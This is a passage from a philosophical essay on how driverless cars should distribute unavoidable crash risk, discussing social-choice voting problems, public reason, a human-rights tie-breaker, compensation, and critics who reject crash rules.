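The ambulance isn't a perfect comparison for a crash in which harm is unavoidable, because it can stop without hitting anyone. The comparison is a stronger objection to a rule that steers the car at someone who was in no danger, such as the cyclist, than to a rule for choosing between people whom the car already threatens.

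Kamm holds that the man on the side track may turn the trolley back. Similarly, a cyclist could think that legislators were entitled to adopt a rule that puts her at risk and still think she may protect herself.

Liu illustrates where that might lead with an imagined "immunity device", a transmitter that makes driverless cars steer away from whoever carries it. At first, perhaps, only a few people whom society especially wants to protect have one. Others then want one too, but the device can't protect everybody, because the car has to hit someone. Manufacturers would have to rank the devices, and the car would hit whoever had the lowest rank. Each person's wish to protect herself is understandable, but the result would be appalling. This is a good reason to have a common rule that nobody can buy her way out of, even if it leaves some people with a complaint.

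Fault may weaken some of these complaints. Kamm notes that the people in trolley cases are usually equally innocent, whereas in a real crash some may be more liable to harm than others. The pedestrians who crossed on red may have a weaker complaint than the cyclist. But fault can't settle a conflict between the cyclist and the passenger, because neither has done anything wrong.

### Does disagreement make every rule unfair?

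The critics are right that these rules conflict and that no calculation can reconcile them, but several rules can still be fair while others are unfair. People disagree about how steeply taxes should rise with income, and perhaps no single schedule is the fair one, yet a tax only on left-handed people would clearly be unfair. Similarly, a rule that always sent the car into the cyclist would be hard to defend, since hitting the wall would mean fewer expected deaths and a lower maximum risk.

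If several rules are acceptable, the passenger can't expect proof that justice required the car to hit the wall, but she can expect whoever chose that rule to have had the right to choose it. Immanuel Kant thought that when moral equals reasonably disagree about their rights, only a legitimate public authority can settle the dispute in a way that respects their equality, and only under laws to which everyone could consent. On this view, a carmaker that chooses the rule is imposing its own opinion on other people, even if its opinion is correct. A legislature can choose the same rule without doing this, because nobody involved in the conflict is then acting as judge in her own case.

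This seems the best answer to the objection, but part of the objection still holds. A fair procedure can give people a good reason to obey the rule and not exempt themselves from it, but it doesn't show that the person who loses had the weaker claim.

### Leaving the choice to politics

Himmelreich thinks society needs a compromise instead of a moral theory, and calls the design of crash rules a problem of "social choice". As Keeling explains, economists who study social choice look for a procedure that combines people's preferred rankings of policies into one ranking for society. The obvious procedure is a vote, but votes can go wrong in ways that matter for crash rules.

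Suppose a town has equal numbers of people who only drive, only walk and only cycle, and they all vote for whatever is safest for them in the invented crash. The options are always to brake, always to hit the wall, or to use the equal-risk lottery. The lottery loses to braking, which is safer for drivers and cyclists, and to hitting the wall, which is safer for walkers and cyclists. So the vote eliminates the only option that treats all four people in the crash equally. Between braking and hitting the wall, drivers' and walkers' votes cancel out, so the cyclists decide, though neither option endangers them.

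People who vote on principle may have a different problem. Suppose they divide into three equal groups with these rankings:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fewest deaths | Best worst case | Equal chances |
| B | Best worst case | Equal chances | Fewest deaths |
| C | Equal chances | Fewest deaths | Best worst case |

Two-thirds of the town prefer fewest deaths to the best worst case, two-thirds prefer the best worst case to equal chances, and two-thirds prefer equal chances to fewest deaths. Whichever rule wins, there is another that most people prefer. If the town votes on one pair of rules at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide which rule wins.

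Nyholm points out that Himmelreich's proposal is closer to Rawls's "overlapping consensus" than to a simple vote. In such a consensus, people with different moral outlooks support the same arrangement, each for their own reasons. Nyholm also cites Javier Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues for the view that the problem is political. Claudia Brändle and Michael Schmidt defend a Rawlsian approach based on *public reason*, which requires citizens to justify binding laws by reasons that others can accept without sharing their religion or philosophy. They hope such a solution can be both politically acceptable and ethical.

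Public reason would exclude the worst rules. A company couldn't defend a passenger-first rule by saying that passengers pay for the car, since pedestrians have no reason to accept that. Nor could anyone defend a rule by appealing to a religious view of whose life is worth more. But public reason wouldn't settle the central conflict, between the wall and braking. A person can defend the wall by saying that fewer people die, and braking by saying that nobody faces more than a 35% risk, and any citizen can understand both reasons and take them seriously. Choosing between them would require some further decision, such as a vote in parliament.

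The fairness of that decision depends on who takes part. Liu observes that the bystander in the trolley problem has nothing to gain, while a manufacturer profits from protecting its customers. He wants the public debate to include pedestrians and others outside the car, which he compares to asking the workers on the track what should happen. Such a debate can easily leave people out. In the British consultation, for example, no disability group answered the early call for evidence. A legislature could also review the rule after a few years, using crash figures for each group of road users, so that people who had lost more than expected would have another chance to change it.

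### Human rights as a tie-breaker

Paulo and Kirchmair offer a more definite method. They start from "collective reflective equilibrium in practice", which Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane devised for controversial new technologies. Rawls used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the process of adjusting moral principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. The collective version compares moral theories with the public's preferences, after researchers have tried to remove biases from the surveys. A policy has more support the better it matches both. If the result is unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights to decide.

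Hölzer applies this to age. The Moral Machine found a strong preference for saving the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment when that was an option. Moral theories disagree as well. On Paulo and Kirchmair's account, Kantian ethics forbids a car to distinguish between people by age, while utilitarianism favours younger people because they have more life ahead of them. The human right to equality then decides the matter, so the car must ignore age.

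Hölzer objects that the method doesn't specify how to balance public opinion against theory. Suppose 60% of people and one of three leading theories favour the wall, while 40% of people and the other two theories favour braking. If opinion and theory count equally, the wall scores 0.47 and braking 0.53. The wall wins if public opinion gets more than 62.5% of the weight, so the result depends on the weights, as it does with the Munich planner. The scores would also change if somebody added a fourth theory. Paulo and Kirchmair could answer that the method is a guide for careful discussion and not a formula, but then two careful committees might follow it and adopt opposite rules.

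Hölzer also doubts that human rights add an independent consideration. Kantian ethics already prohibits age discrimination, so appealing to a right against it may count the same argument twice. Governments interpret human rights differently, too. Paulo and Kirchmair suggest using regional human rights where the surveys are regional, but cars can cross borders, and Hölzer asks whether each country would then need its own version of the software.

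His most important objection is that the tie-breaker may exclude some policies without selecting one. In the invented crash, everyone has a right to life, and neither braking nor hitting the wall discriminates by age, sex or status. Human rights would stop a car from favouring the younger pedestrian, but they don't obviously require it to favour the pedestrians over the passenger.

Paulo and Kirchmair's own rules also conflict in this case. Saving the greater number favours the wall, while respecting traffic rules and limiting active interference favour braking. They call reducing risk the overarching principle. Hölzer thinks braking serves that principle best, but in the invented crash the risks are known, and braking has the highest total risk. The method is better at explaining why cars should ignore personal characteristics than at choosing between people once those characteristics are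 ignored.

### What compensation can repair

If no rule can satisfy everyone, society might compensate those who lose. The law already accepts that a person can owe compensation for harm he was right to cause. In 1910, Minnesota's highest court made a ship's owner pay for damage to another man's dock, even though it thought the crew had acted prudently in keeping the ship tied there during a violent storm. Similarly, a company could pay an injured cyclist without admitting that its rule was wrong.

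Compensation works best when money can replace most of what people have lost. If the engineers paid for every flooded house in the country town, the families could rebuild or move away, and the arrangement might be fair even though the town flooded every year. A cyclist with a broken leg can recover her medical costs and lost wages, but money can't undo the months of pain. A person who dies receives nothing, since any payment goes to her family and compensates them for their own loss.

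Money also can't settle who should have been at risk. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the company offered her family a financial settlement, and Nyholm reports that many commentators felt Uber had escaped proper legal responsibility. A family may want to know why the car acted as it did, and may want the company to accept responsibility and change the software. After one of its cars hit a bus in 2016, Google accepted partial responsibility and promised to improve its cars' predictions of how buses behave. The same demands would arise after a trolley case, even though nobody was asking who deserved to be hit in either of these crashes. A private settlement could leave all of those demands unmet.

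Badly designed compensation could make the distribution of harm worse. If payments depend mainly on lost earnings, killing a retired pedestrian costs a company less than killing a well-paid passenger. Software can't detect salaries, but a company that adjusted its cars to reduce its insurance bills might gradually shift risk towards districts where claims are small. A fixed minimum payment for each death would reduce this incentive. Better still, some of the money could pay for prevention, such as training data that helps cars recognise wheelchair users sooner.

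### Should anyone set a rule at all?

Some critics go further and reject writing rules for these crashes. Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic (2018), in *Avoiding the Intrinsic Unfairness of the Trolley Problem*, want researchers to work on preventing crashes instead of deciding who should die in them. They think the trolley problem is unfair because it assumes that some people's lives are worth more than others'. They also think a car is unlikely to have the information such a rule would need, since its sensors may judge the size of a group by the space it takes up.

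The charge of unfairness applies to versions that ask whether to hit a doctor or a homeless person, but not to the invented crash, which gives no information about anyone's worth and where the conflict arises because all four lives matter equally. The advice to concentrate on avoiding crashes is still good. Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic note, for example, that a car can calculate the highest speed at which it could stop within the free space around it. A car that kept to that speed would face fewer dilemmas, though someone could still step into the space too late for it to stop.

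They also regard a company's decision to use a cheaper sensor that provides worse information as an ethical one. That decision saves the buyer money but puts people outside the car in more danger. Any sensor the company chooses distributes risk among people, as does any decision about what the car does in the last second before a crash.

Two other critics whom Nyholm discusses raise objections that leave room for some rules. John Harris objects to machines that judge who should live or die, but he wants society to settle such matters through slow legal and moral deliberation, which could well produce a rule. Nassim JafariNaimi argues that real situations are uncertain, that our place in them matters, and that principles which seem to solve imaginary cases may not suit real ones. These are reasons to keep a rule modest and revise it often. The German Commission held that nobody can clearly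 standardise genuine dilemmas, which is likewise a reason to avoid detailed instructions, but it still prohibited sorting victims by personal features.

A critic who argues that nobody should set a rule would have to show that the people who lose under a rule would have less to complain about without one. This might be true if the alternative were a human driver's startled reaction, which nobody planned. With driverless cars, the alternative is whatever the company's engineers built, and the company has a commercial reason to protect its passengers. The cyclist would face a danger that somebody else had effectively chosen for her, with no say in it and no published rule to challenge.

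A legislature that feels unable to rank outcomes can still adopt a limited rule. It could forbid cars to steer at anyone who isn't already in danger and leave the rest to engineers. This would protect the cyclist, but the company would still choose between the pedestrians and the passenger.
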